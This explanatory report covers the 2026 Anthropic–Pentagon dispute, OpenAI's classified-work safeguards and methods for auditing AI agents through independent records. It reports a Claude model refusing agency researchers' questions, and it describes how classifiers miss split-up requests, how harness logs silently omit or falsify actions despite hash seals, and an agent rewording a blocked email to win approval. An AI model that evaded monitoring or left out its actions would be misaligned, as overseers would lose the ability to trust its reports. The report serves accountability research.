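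In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department insisted on a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to the company's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute. He also gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second implied it was essential. He publicly refused on 26 February.

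At 3:47 p.m. the next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as Hegseth's to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated 2 March, after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March. On 4 March Michael was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

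Also on 27 February, the department agreed terms with OpenAI for running its models on classified networks. OpenAI published some of the terms the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added an amendment on 2 March. It asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company and opposed the designation of Anthropic. In an internal memorandum that reached the press, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his opinion needs checking against the terms.

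### What Anthropic could enforce

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's orders in March and ruled for the company on 27 August, finding that the government had punished it for its public criticism. Her findings of fact, based on evidence the government did not rebut, are more useful here than the ruling because they describe what Anthropic could see and do.

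The usage policy for military work was "purely contractual", and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. The company could not read the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the software that produced them could not block anything. Fortune reported in February that the two limits were also built into the models, but Judge Lin's order is the better evidence on this point.

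If an office in the department had used Claude for mass surveillance in 2025, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or from a partner. An Anthropic executive once questioned, in a remark to a software vendor, how the military had used Claude in an operation. Anthropic gave the court press reports identifying the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or reliability. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael still cited the remark in his risk memorandum.

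### A ruling against blocks that work

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The opinion begins by describing Anthropic's refusal to relax "contractual prohibitions", but the reasoning depends on how the company trains its models.

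The result depended on the statute's wording. The statute in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the one in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. The judges accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions" but considered its motives irrelevant. The dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

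Steptoe, a law firm, adds that the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The agency was probably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic fixed the problem when it found out. The two courts' accounts may be partly compatible, since training could make a model refuse some requests even if training could not enforce a whole usage policy.

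Under the ruling, a supplier that builds a working block into its product has "manipulated" it and risks exclusion. If the supplier only writes the limit into its contract, it can't tell whether the customer obeys it. Seventeen former national security officials argued in a brief on 20 October that no company could keep a commitment to safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud company that threatened to cut off a government customer for unpaid bills would also qualify for designation.

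The case was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the request because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

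Two days after the government's filing, Michael complained on CNBC that Anthropic's terms of service excluded work the department needed, including weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). But a RedState article broadly sympathetic to the government lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic permitted. Settling that disagreement would require reading the contract.

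### OpenAI's safeguards, one at a time

OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It criticises other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies, and Judge Lin's findings suggest this is a fair criticism of Claude Gov. The five parts of OpenAI's own list of guardrails provide very different amounts of evidence.

OpenAI's three red lines bar the department from using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. By themselves, the red lines provide no way to detect violations and no record of how the technology is used. The amendment of 2 March made the surveillance red line more specific by prohibiting deliberate tracking of US persons, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers, which addresses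 Amodei's worry about purchased records. OpenAI also reports that the department affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use the service without a new agreement, but this affirmation doesn't appear in the two amended clauses that OpenAI published. An inspector could check whether those agencies were using the service with a list of accounts, although the list wouldn't show whether an approved office had passed its results to the NSA.

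The second safeguard is cloud-only deployment. OpenAI keeps the model on servers and does not install it on "edge devices", which are computers in the field, such as the one inside a drone. An inventory of where copies of the model run would show a breach, and OpenAI and the server host could presumably read it. OpenAI reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is plausible for a drone that has to keep flying when an enemy jams its radio, but less convincing for a weapon that receives its target before launch, because a model on a distant server could choose the target and other software could pass it to the weapon.

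OpenAI also runs what it calls a safety stack, a set of technical protections that includes classifiers. These could detect a forbidden request as it arrives and leave the most useful record, containing the request, the answer, the classifier's score and any block. Cleared OpenAI staff could probably read it. OpenAI does not specify how long it keeps such records, who else may read them, or whether they are stored on a network that the department administers. The company retains "full discretion" over the stack, so it can strengthen a classifier without asking the department, and presumably weaken one without telling the public.

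The fourth safeguard is engineers and safety researchers with security clearances. They may be the only safeguard that could discover what a request was for, because they can ask the person who made it. But OpenAI describes them only as "in the loop", which could mean that they approve requests, review flagged ones or give occasional advice. There is no record of what they see unless they write it down, and that record would usually be classified. An engineer who saw something troubling might not be able to describe it to OpenAI managers who lacked clearance. The engineers' job also includes helping the department use the product, which gives them some reason not to annoy the people they would be reporting.

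Finally, OpenAI could terminate the contract if the department broke it. The written notice would leave a clear record, but OpenAI would need the other safeguards to show that a violation took place, and termination can't recall answers the department already has. The threat is also less credible than it was before February 2026. Hegseth was willing to consider compelling a company to supply its model, and he told Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months after he blacklisted it.

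The government's objection to Anthropic applies well to its arrangement with OpenAI. Michael warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation. By the time of Judge Lin's ruling, the government had largely abandoned that claim about Claude Gov. OpenAI runs its own safety stack and updates its classifiers, so it could interfere with a live operation much more easily than Anthropic could. The department agreed to this in its contract, but the appeals court's reading of "manipulate" seems to cover it too.

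### What a classifier cannot see

A classifier can catch a user who states a forbidden purpose, for example by asking for a profile of everyone who attended a protest. It has much more trouble when the purpose is not in the text. Suppose an analyst pastes in thirty days of location data from one phone and asks where its owner sleeps. The owner might be a foreign spy, a kidnapped soldier or an American journalist. The data may identify the phone only by a number, so the prompt and the answer could be the same for all three. Whether the request is allowed depends on who the owner is and which legal authority the analyst is using, but the classifier never receives the case file that contains those facts. The software could ask the analyst to state a purpose, but the classifier would check only what the analyst chose to write.

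Mass surveillance would also consist largely of requests like this one, repeated for thousands of phones. A classifier that scores one exchange at a time would pass each of them. OpenAI could count similar requests across accounts because it runs the service itself. But the count would be unreliable if another company's software sat between the analyst and the model and divided the work into small pieces.

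The answer can also be used in ways the classifier doesn't detect. If an officer asks the model to rank forty buildings by how likely they are to contain a radar, the officer might use the list to plan a reconnaissance flight, or targeting software might send the first five addresses to armed drones without anyone checking them. The exchange with the model is the same in both cases. The evidence of what happened next is in the drones' control system, which belongs to the department.

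Suppose the department sends a million requests a day, of which 100 break the rules. The classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. Staff would then have to review about 1,090 flagged requests a day, of which only 90, or about one in twelve, would be real violations. To tell which, they would often have to ask the department what a request was for. They would not review the ten violations that the classifier missed.

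### Limits that depend on the customer's rules

Even a perfect classifier would need a fixed rule to apply. OpenAI's red line on weapons has no exceptions, but its contract with Hegseth's department bars using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department writes its own policy. If it decided next year that software may shoot down incoming drones without a person's approval, and no law or regulation required human control, the clause would no longer cover those weapons, even though the contract had not changed.

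The clause may not be very strict even under present policy. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a government lawyer could distinguish from human control. The red line on high-stakes decisions is conditional in the same way, because the contract covers only decisions that need a human's approval "under the same authorities". The original surveillance clause prohibited only "unconstrained" monitoring of private information. The March amendment is stricter, but it prohibits only intentional surveillance, and intent may not be evident from a prompt.

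OpenAI maintains that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published wording supports this in one place, a sentence on testing that cites the directive with its date, 25 January 2023. The clause on human control cites no date, so the department could argue that "Department policy" means whatever policy is in force at the time. An unpublished clause might settle the matter in OpenAI's favour.

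Anthropic's two restrictions applied regardless of the department's policy, but the company had no way to see whether anyone followed them. OpenAI can probably see much better how the department uses its models, but the department may be able to change the rules it has to follow.

### Who could verify the limits

OpenAI promises safeguards and also states that its architecture will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". This is an improvement on Claude Gov. If OpenAI controls the servers that hold the logs, it has a record of the department's requests that the department can't quietly edit, much like the patrol vehicle's tracker in the perimeter example.

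But a log of blocked requests can't establish that nobody crossed a red line, because it leaves out the requests that the classifiers missed. To estimate how many they missed, someone would have to send forbidden requests on purpose and count how many got through. OpenAI's announcement gives no such figures. Some violations also wouldn't be visible in the exchange, for the reasons above.

The word "independently" also needs qualifying. OpenAI is independent of the department, but it has a stake in showing that its own safety stack works as promised. If its staff found a serious violation, they would have to accuse a large customer that had recently blacklisted a competitor, whereas a report of no violations would suit both parties. A sceptical outsider would therefore want someone else to examine the logs, but the published terms do not mention access for an inspector general, a congressional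 committee or an outside auditor. The department planned a working group with AI companies and cloud providers that could discuss such access, but OpenAI describes it only as a forum for "ongoing dialogue".

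## The view that a guardrail counts only if records can test it

OpenAI has promised to verify that nobody crosses its red lines, but it hasn't specified which records would reveal a violation. Zhao argues that nobody can check a claim about an AI agent until whoever makes the claim has specified which records would disprove it. People who hold this view accept that a guardrail without records might work, as the technical block in the base's dispatch software could. But they think such a guardrail gives outsiders no reason to believe the operator's statement.

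### Four elements and three verdicts

Zhao calls a claim auditable when its author has specified four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy it refers to, and which version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records that would settle it, which an auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

"Our agent is safe" can't be tested against records because it contains no rule to check. "An analyst confirms every alert before a patrol is sent" is slightly better because it suggests a rule, but it doesn't specify the version of the standing order, the period covered or the records to be checked. The operator needs to set the rule before reading the records, since otherwise it could choose one that they happen to satisfy.

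Most promises about guardrails take the form "every action of this kind met this policy". Records contradict such a claim if they establish that even one genuine action in its scope broke the policy. They support it if every action in scope complied and there is evidence that the records captured them all. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

These rules make a claim much easier to contradict than to support, because one exception is enough to contradict it, even if half the other records are gone. But when the violation is something missing, such as an approval that nobody gave, the approval log must be complete for the relevant period. Otherwise, the approval might have been given and its entry lost.

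The "undecidable" verdict is probably the most useful part of the scheme for security work, because an agency without records could no longer report "no evidence of a violation".

### What financial auditors already do

Most of this is familiar to accountants, and Zhao openly borrows from them. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. Before accepting such work, a practitioner checks whether suitable criteria exist and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. In Zhao's version, the policy supplies the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and the records are the evidence. "Undecidable" roughly corresponds to the case where a practitioner can't obtain assurance and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, so the practitioner must disclaim a conclusion or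 withdraw.

Zhao also borrows the distinction between occurrence and completeness. Occurrence means the recorded events happened, and completeness means every event that should be in the record is there. The accountancy body ACCA tells its exam candidates that the two tests run in opposite directions. To test whether recorded sales occurred, an auditor picks entries in the ledger and looks for the orders and dispatch notes behind them. To test completeness, the auditor starts from the orders and looks for the ledger entries.

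An inspector on the base who starts from the imagery tool's log and looks for the matching patrols is testing occurrence, or whether the logged events happened. Even a check of every line would not reveal a patrol that the log left out. To find it, the inspector would need to start from another list of patrols.

Zhao leaves out parts of professional practice, including sampling and materiality (the idea that some errors are too small to matter). A financial auditor who gives "reasonable assurance" has reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and may pass accounts that contain small mistakes. Zhao's rule for "every" claims makes no such allowance. That would be a harsh way to grade a security unit, but the operator's own claim used the word "every". A unit that wants some tolerance could claim that 95% of patrols followed a confirmation, if it decided in advance how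 to count the undecidable ones.

### Coverage, authorisation and completeness

An AI agent often writes the only record of its actions, and sometimes of its approvals. Zhao therefore adds three conditions to ordinary audit practice and illustrates them with hypothetical records from the firm whose agent sends external emails.

The firm claims that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March met version 3 of a policy, which requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the file beforehand. The agent, a server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway each keep records. One email conforms because the server recorded the approval four seconds before the gateway delivered the same file to the same recipient. A second contradicts the claim because it had only a chat-window confirmation. A third cannot be classified because a storage migration destroyed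 the server's log for that hour. The gateway also recorded a fourth email that is missing from the agent's log. It cannot be classified either, because a person may have sent it from the same account.

**Coverage by an independent record.** Suppose an inspector is checking whether every patrol was confirmed and has only the imagery tool's log, which lists 40 patrols, all with confirmations. The base may have sent exactly those 40, or it may have sent a 41st without confirmation that the log omitted. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule based only on the log must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a 41st patrol, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't, so the verdict must be "undecidable". A record that the tool doesn't write can distinguish the two cases, because it would contain the extra patrol.

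This is the core of Zhao's proof, and the other two conditions follow from the same reasoning. The proof assumes that the independent writer is accurate and that the audited party may leave out actions but never invents them. The second assumption favors the operator, because a self-written log would be worth even less if it could also contain invented actions.

Omissions of this kind can happen unintentionally. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the software that calls tools on an AI model's behalf and records what happened. They ran a widely used harness, SWE-agent, unmodified. In 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, the harness rejected some of the model's tool calls and recorded neither the calls nor the rejections. The researchers noticed only because their test environment kept a separate ledger. In a later test, comparing records with that ledger exposed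 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. These were coding tasks in a laboratory, so the rates are weak evidence of what would happen on a military base, but they show that keeping a separate record can work well.

An approval has to cover the specific action taken, and someone other than the audited party has to record it. If the standing order requires approval of a specific alert, an analyst who confirms alert 0417 at the north fence hasn't approved a patrol to the south gate. And if only the tool records confirmations, the inspector can't tell whether the analyst clicked or nobody did. The software update that marks alerts as confirmed after sixty seconds would create this problem. Zhao cites a draft internet standard for agent identity, under which confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

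Suppliers often offer tamper-evident logs as the answer to these worries, but such logs can reveal only changes to existing entries, not whether entries are false or missing. Dai and colleagues made a harness falsify its own record in 28 runs, dropping the model's reply in half and inventing a sentence in the rest. The harness protected its log with a hash chain, a kind of cryptographic seal, and the seal verified all 28 times. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, similarly concludes that sealing a log with an outside party does not establish that the log captured everything.

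Meeting all three conditions still doesn't guarantee support. The mail gateway settles the firm's claim only if the agent can't send email without going through it.

### Forty-one patrols

The base's statement needs some repair before anyone can test it. Read literally, it says that analysts confirm every alert, although they reject more than half of them. What the operator presumably means is this:

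> From 2 to 8 March 2026, every patrol the base sent in response to a camera alert left after a signed-in analyst had confirmed that alert on the console, as version 3 of the standing order requires.

The question can be settled using three logs. The imagery tool writes the first, which lists alerts and their status. The analyst console writes the second, which records who confirmed what and when, and the base's IT section administers it. The third comes from the radio dispatch system, which is run by the communications section and logs every patrol order. Under Zhao's decision rule, the time of the radio order counts as the time the patrol was sent.

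The inspector starts from the dispatch log, which shows 41 patrols to the fence that week.

| Patrols | What the logs show | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | The console log has a confirmation of the same alert before the radio order | Conforms |
| 1 | The console log has a confirmation 40 seconds after the radio order | Violates the standing order |
| 1 | The tool's log marks the alert "confirmed", but a disk failure destroyed the console record | Undecidable |
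| 1 | The tool's log has no alert for this patrol, and the console log has no confirmation | Undecidable |

The late confirmation contradicts the whole claim if the clocks agree to within 40 seconds and the console log is complete for the period before the radio order. The disk failure makes the log's completeness worth checking. If the failure destroyed only an hour of Tuesday's log and the late confirmation was on Friday, the finding stands. If it had also affected Friday's log, the analyst might have confirmed the alert in time and then clicked again, and the inspector would have to call that patrol undecidable too.

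For the patrol with the lost record, the inspector would be wrong to accept the tool's own log as proof of compliance, because the tool would also show "confirmed" if the alert had timed out. Reporting a violation would be equally wrong, since the analyst may well have done the job properly. The inspector can still report the lost hour as a failure of record-keeping.

The patrol that is missing from the tool's log is more worrying. The base may have sent it because a farmer phoned to report a broken fence, in which case no alert was involved and the claim doesn't cover it. Or the tool may have raised an alert and failed to log it, in which case the base sent a patrol without any confirmation. The dispatch log would show which happened if radio operators noted the reason for each patrol, which is an easy change.

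The records show that 38 of 41 patrols, or 93%, followed the standing order, but the claim is still contradicted by one late confirmation. Without that late confirmation, the claim would have been undecidable, because two other patrols would have remained unresolved. For the claim to be "supported", the base would also have to resolve those two and show that no patrol can leave without a radio order. If the duty officer sent two guards out on foot by shouting across the yard, they would appear in none of the three logs, though a gate log might include them.

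Operators have an incentive to lose records that would count against them, because losing Friday's console log changes the verdict from "contradicted" to "undecidable", which sounds better. Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't settle a claim, but leaves this as a question for discussion. One remedy would be to make the base also claim that it keeps every console record for a year. The lost hour would contradict that claim whatever the analysts had done.

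### Human in the loop, full logging and no mass surveillance

The same method works unevenly on the promises that security agencies make most often.

"Human in the loop" doesn't specify what the human does or when. A police force that uses face matching could claim more specifically that in 2026 no officer arrested anyone on the basis of a match until a trained examiner had compared the two photographs and agreed, as version 2 of the force's policy requires. An inspector could test this claim fairly well using the matching tool's log, the examiners' case files and the custody records, if they contained two details. Custody staff would have to record when a match had played a part in an arrest, because the inspector would start from the arrests. The examiner's approval would also have to name one photograph. If the tool returns twenty candidates and the examiner approves "the search result",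 nobody can establish later which face the examiner thought was the right one.

An agent's log can't by itself confirm the claim that "all actions are logged", because it wouldn't show what the agent left out. For an agent that defends a government network by changing firewall rules, the firewall's own history of changes could serve as an independent record for an inspector to compare with the log. A change that appears only in the firewall's history would contradict the claim, if the inspector could establish that the agent made it. An entry that appears only in the agent's log would suggest that the agent recorded a change that never took effect. The comparison also requires details of each action, such as which address the agent blocked. Zhao notes that the draft standard on agent identity lists seven minimum fields for an audit record, which include the requested action but not details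 such as an email's recipient. Even a perfect match would support only a claim about firewall changes, because the firewall's history wouldn't show other actions, such as deleting files.

"No mass surveillance" is the hardest guardrail to test because it has no agreed policy behind it. People disagree on what counts as surveillance and how many people make it "mass". OpenAI's contract adds a test of intent, which logs don't record. An agency could replace the promise with something narrower, for example that no analyst searched the location records of more than 100 people in a day without a warrant number. Auditors could check that against the database's query log and the court's list of warrants. But an agency could keep this rule and still break the promise, by searching 99 people's records a day for a year or asking a partner service to run the searches, so compliance wouldn't prove that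 it conducts no mass surveillance. The narrow rule is still worth having, because a search of 50,000 phones without a warrant would break it.

### What the system has to record

Zhao's paper extends *Auditable Agents*, an earlier framework from April 2026 by an overlapping group of researchers. *Auditable Agents* covers what a log needs before an auditor can judge a single action.

An action's context is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent changes the wording and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. A log with only the final email would show no sign of the block, and an auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had fixed a mistake or worked around a rule.

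*Auditable Agents* also proves that if a policy depends on information the log format never stores, compliance is undecidable however many events the log contains. A base with ten million alert records but no analyst identities can't show that a signed-in analyst confirmed any of them. The important decision therefore comes early, when someone designs the log. The paper proposes an "Auditability Card", a short form on which developers state what their system records, which policies those records can be used to check, and what happens when logs go missing. Zhao's worksheet uses the card's answers to list the records for a claim.

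The framework's main weakness is that nobody has yet used it for a full audit. Its supporting experiments tested separate parts, with tools the same researchers built. Zhao's method is also untested.

International guidance has moved in the same direction, though not as far. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced after a conference that May, has a companion report on AI agents. One of the report's ten principles is auditability, which means that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a task and afterwards. The principle goes further than Zhao in one respect, because logs should also include the agent's reasoning, such as plans it considered and rejected. But it doesn't call for a record from a second writer, and the "authorised parties" could all work for the operator. A base could follow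 the principle by keeping a detailed, tamper-evident log from the imagery tool alone, and an inspector still couldn't find the 41st patrol.

Zhao sees a similar gap in the EU's AI Act, because Article 12 requires high-risk systems to keep logs without specifying which records would settle a given claim.

### Cost and false precision

An obvious objection to this record-keeping is its expense, which in security work comes mainly from staff and secure storage rather than computing time. In *Auditable Agents*, a program that intercepted each of an agent's actions, checked it against policy and wrote a signed record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, while the model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. The base would also need people to match alert numbers across three systems, inspectors with clearances, and secure storage for a second set of sensitive records.

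Two things reduce the drawbacks of keeping a second record. It often exists already, because armed forces log radio orders and police forces log arrests for their own reasons. Zhao also wants the second writer to keep only the fields that the decision rule needs. The dispatch log, for example, needs only an alert number and a time, so an intruder who stole it would not learn which camera fails in fog.

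A subtler objection is that these verdicts look more exact than they are. The auditable version of a promise can be much narrower than the one the public heard. Zhao's own email claim leaves out every message without an attachment, and the perimeter claim leaves out people the tool never flagged. If the base announced that an inspector had found its claim "supported", most listeners would take this as a verdict on the original promise, or on the tool as a whole. The worksheet includes a line for what the records cannot test, but this helps only if the operator publishes it next to the result.

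Staff may also start to manipulate the records. *Accountability Capture* (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems about how record-keeping affects their organisations. According to the summary in *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), most of those who reported a change thought it was positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, put events into flattering categories, or falsified entries. Records written independently of the analysts are a partial defence, because an analyst who wants to hide a late confirmation would have to change the dispatch log as well. They don't prevent analysts from clicking "confirm" on time without looking.

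### Rules that need judgement

The most serious objection in military work is that the important rules don't have yes-or-no answers. Expected civilian harm must not be "excessive", and the Pentagon's weapons directive requires "appropriate" human judgement. *Auditable Agents* covers only what it calls structural policies, which software can check, such as a rule that a tool needs prior approval. Zhao likewise says that rules about meaning can't be checked this way.

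Brandes, an independent researcher who builds on Zhao's work, offers a way to keep some of the benefit. He separates four questions about the record of a disputed decision: whether it has the right format, whether its answers are specific enough to use, whether it is true, and whether the decision was right. Software can check only the format. When Brandes damaged three invented records in 164 ways, the format check rejected every copy with a required field deleted and none of the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the limits were all blank.

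Real records can be nearly as empty. Brandes examined 25 statements that online platforms had submitted to an EU database to explain why they restricted someone's content or account. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. This count is approximate because a language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding.

For an air strike, this means an auditor without legal training could check whether a legal adviser recorded an estimate of civilian deaths beforehand, and whether the officer who approved the strike had seen it. Military lawyers or a court would have to decide whether three expected deaths were excessive for a strike on one radar. The record gives them the reasoning as it stood at the time, which is much better than an explanation someone wrote after the death toll was known. But people who hold this view must also concede a lot. For the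 rules that matter most in war, the records can show that somebody made a judgement and on what grounds, but they can't settle whether it was a good one.

### What the approver understood

Asking for more confirmations wouldn't show what the approver understood, and it may make things worse, because people who approve requests all day tend to trust the machine. Zhao proposes letting one approval cover a defined batch of actions, which can still be checked. That seems sensible for a lawyer who approves ten documents for one client, but it is less reassuring for a commander who approves forty targets at once, because the records could be in perfect order even if the commander had looked at only two of the targets.

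Operators can better check whether analysts are looking at the images by writing more into the policy. The standing order could require the analyst to open the full-size image and keep it on screen for at least ten seconds, and the console could log both. The base could also add false alerts showing an empty fence to the queue. If analysts confirmed four out of ten, the base would have good evidence that they weren't looking, even if every patrol that week had left after a confirmation.

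## The view that law and independent overseers must do the checking

If the base ran that test and its analysts did badly, the security unit would be the first to know and could keep the result to itself. A supplier that found a flaw in its own classifier could do the same. People who want the law to require outside checking think this ability to hide bad results is a more basic problem than missing records. They want statutes that specify which records an agency must keep, and overseers outside the agency who can demand those records.

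### Can an organisation certify itself?

An organisation that judges its own conduct has an interest in the result. The commander who accepted the imagery tool looks better if it works, and so does everyone who promised it would. Companies have the same problem, which is why investors want outside accountants to check the books. But competitors, customers and journalists may also notice when a company misreports its results. Classification prevents most outsiders from seeing a secret system, so the agency that certifies it may be the only one able to discover that the certificate was wrong.

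Good records don't solve this by themselves. Zhao deliberately leaves auditor independence aside, so an operator could specify an excellent claim and then have its own staff read the logs. The security unit might see that the patrol left forty seconds before its confirmation and decide, perhaps correctly, that the clocks were wrong, without anyone outside the unit checking.

Security agencies reply that every extra person who reads their records is a risk. A record of which phone an intelligence tool flagged could expose the informant who supplied the number. Some of the data may belong to a foreign service that shared it on condition that nobody else saw it. If an outsider has to approve each use of a tool, the approval may come too late.

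The argument about speed is strong against approval beforehand but weak against inspection afterwards, because an inspector who reads March's patrol records in May doesn't delay anyone. Secrecy is harder to deal with. Inspectors can have security clearances and read the files on the agency's premises, which reduces the risk of a leak. But few people have both the clearance and the technical skill, and some of them used to work for the agencies. The public also has to trust an inspector whose evidence it can't see. That still seems better than trusting the operator, because the inspector has less to lose from a bad result.

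### What police in the EU will have to record

The EU's AI Act probably has the most detailed logging rules of any AI law. They apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that police, migration and border agencies use. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be built to log events automatically throughout their lives, including events that help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. Article 19 makes providers keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty, unless other law sets a different period. Six months is short for police work. A defendant who first hears about a face match at trial, a year after the arrest, may find that the tool's log is gone unless the rules on criminal evidence preserved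 it.

For most systems the Act doesn't list what the log must contain. It does for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The log must record at least:

- when each use started and ended
- which reference database the system searched
- the input data for which the search led to a match
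- who took part in verifying the result

Suppose an officer runs photographs of twelve demonstrators through a face-matching tool and gets one match. The minimum log includes the photograph that matched, but only the times and the database for the other eleven searches, so an inspector couldn't tell from it whose faces those searches were for. Leaving out the eleven photographs is reasonable on privacy grounds, since storing them would create a new police file on people the tool didn't identify. But it also makes it hard for an inspector to recognise when an officer is searching faces without specific grounds for suspicion, unless the searches produce matches.

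The last field refers to a rule in Article 14 that at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can lift that rule for police, migration and border agencies if legislators consider it disproportionate, so the log might contain only one name. None of the four fields records why the officer made the search or which of several candidates the examiner picked.

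Article 26 fills some of these gaps by requiring records kept outside the tool. Police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect must request authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding, no later than 48 hours after the search. If the answer is no, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search. They must also document each use in the police file and send regulators an annual report.

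This could give an inspector the second writer that Zhao asks for, because the court keeps its own list of authorisations. The inspector would check each search in the tool's log for a matching court decision. But police don't need authorisation to make the first identification of a possible suspect if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence. A search with no court decision could therefore be a violation or a legitimate use of the exception, and the inspector could tell which only from the police file, which the police write themselves.

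Regulators can ask to see the file, but police may withhold "sensitive operational data". AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an archived copy of the original law, limits this exception to operational data whose disclosure could jeopardise the integrity of criminal proceedings. But the police will usually be the first to decide whether a record qualifies, and the regulator may not know enough to object. The same exception applies to the annual reports, which can also combine several deployments into one total. A national total of 40,000 searches, for example, wouldn't show that one force had made half of them.

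None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to apply first to the Annex III uses, which include policing and border control, in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their regulators and assessment procedures.

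A high-risk system already in use on the starting date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that bought a face-matching tool in 2025 and did not change its design could therefore use it for almost five years without the log that Article 12 describes.

### Where the AI Act stops

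The imagery tool on the base does not have to comply with the EU AI Act. *Article 2*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces online, excludes AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies no matter who carries out the activity, so a private contractor running the cameras for the army would also be exempt.

Much depends on the word "exclusively". If the army lent the tool to the border police for a stretch of frontier, that use would fall under the Act. A counter-terrorism unit that matches faces at a railway station is a less clear case, because it could describe its work as national security, which is outside the Act, or as public security, which is inside it. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, the two are difficult to separate in practice, and legal uncertainty is to be expected.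 In the meantime the agency will probably choose how to classify its work, and that choice determines whether a regulator can ask for the log.

The official justification, on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24* page, relies on the EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state, and on the fact that international law governs defence. These are reasons for the EU not to legislate, but they don't show that a military tool can do without logs. A national parliament could impose the same duties on its own army.

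The Act covers police and border systems, but the public will learn little about them from its register. The European Commission's *Article 49* page describes a database in which providers register high-risk systems and public authorities register their use of them. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. *Information to be registered in the EU database of high-risk AI systems*, a marked-up list of the fields from the civil liberties group Statewatch, shows that entries in this section are also shorter. They omit the description of the system's data and operating logic, and the police force's summary of how the system might affect people's rights.

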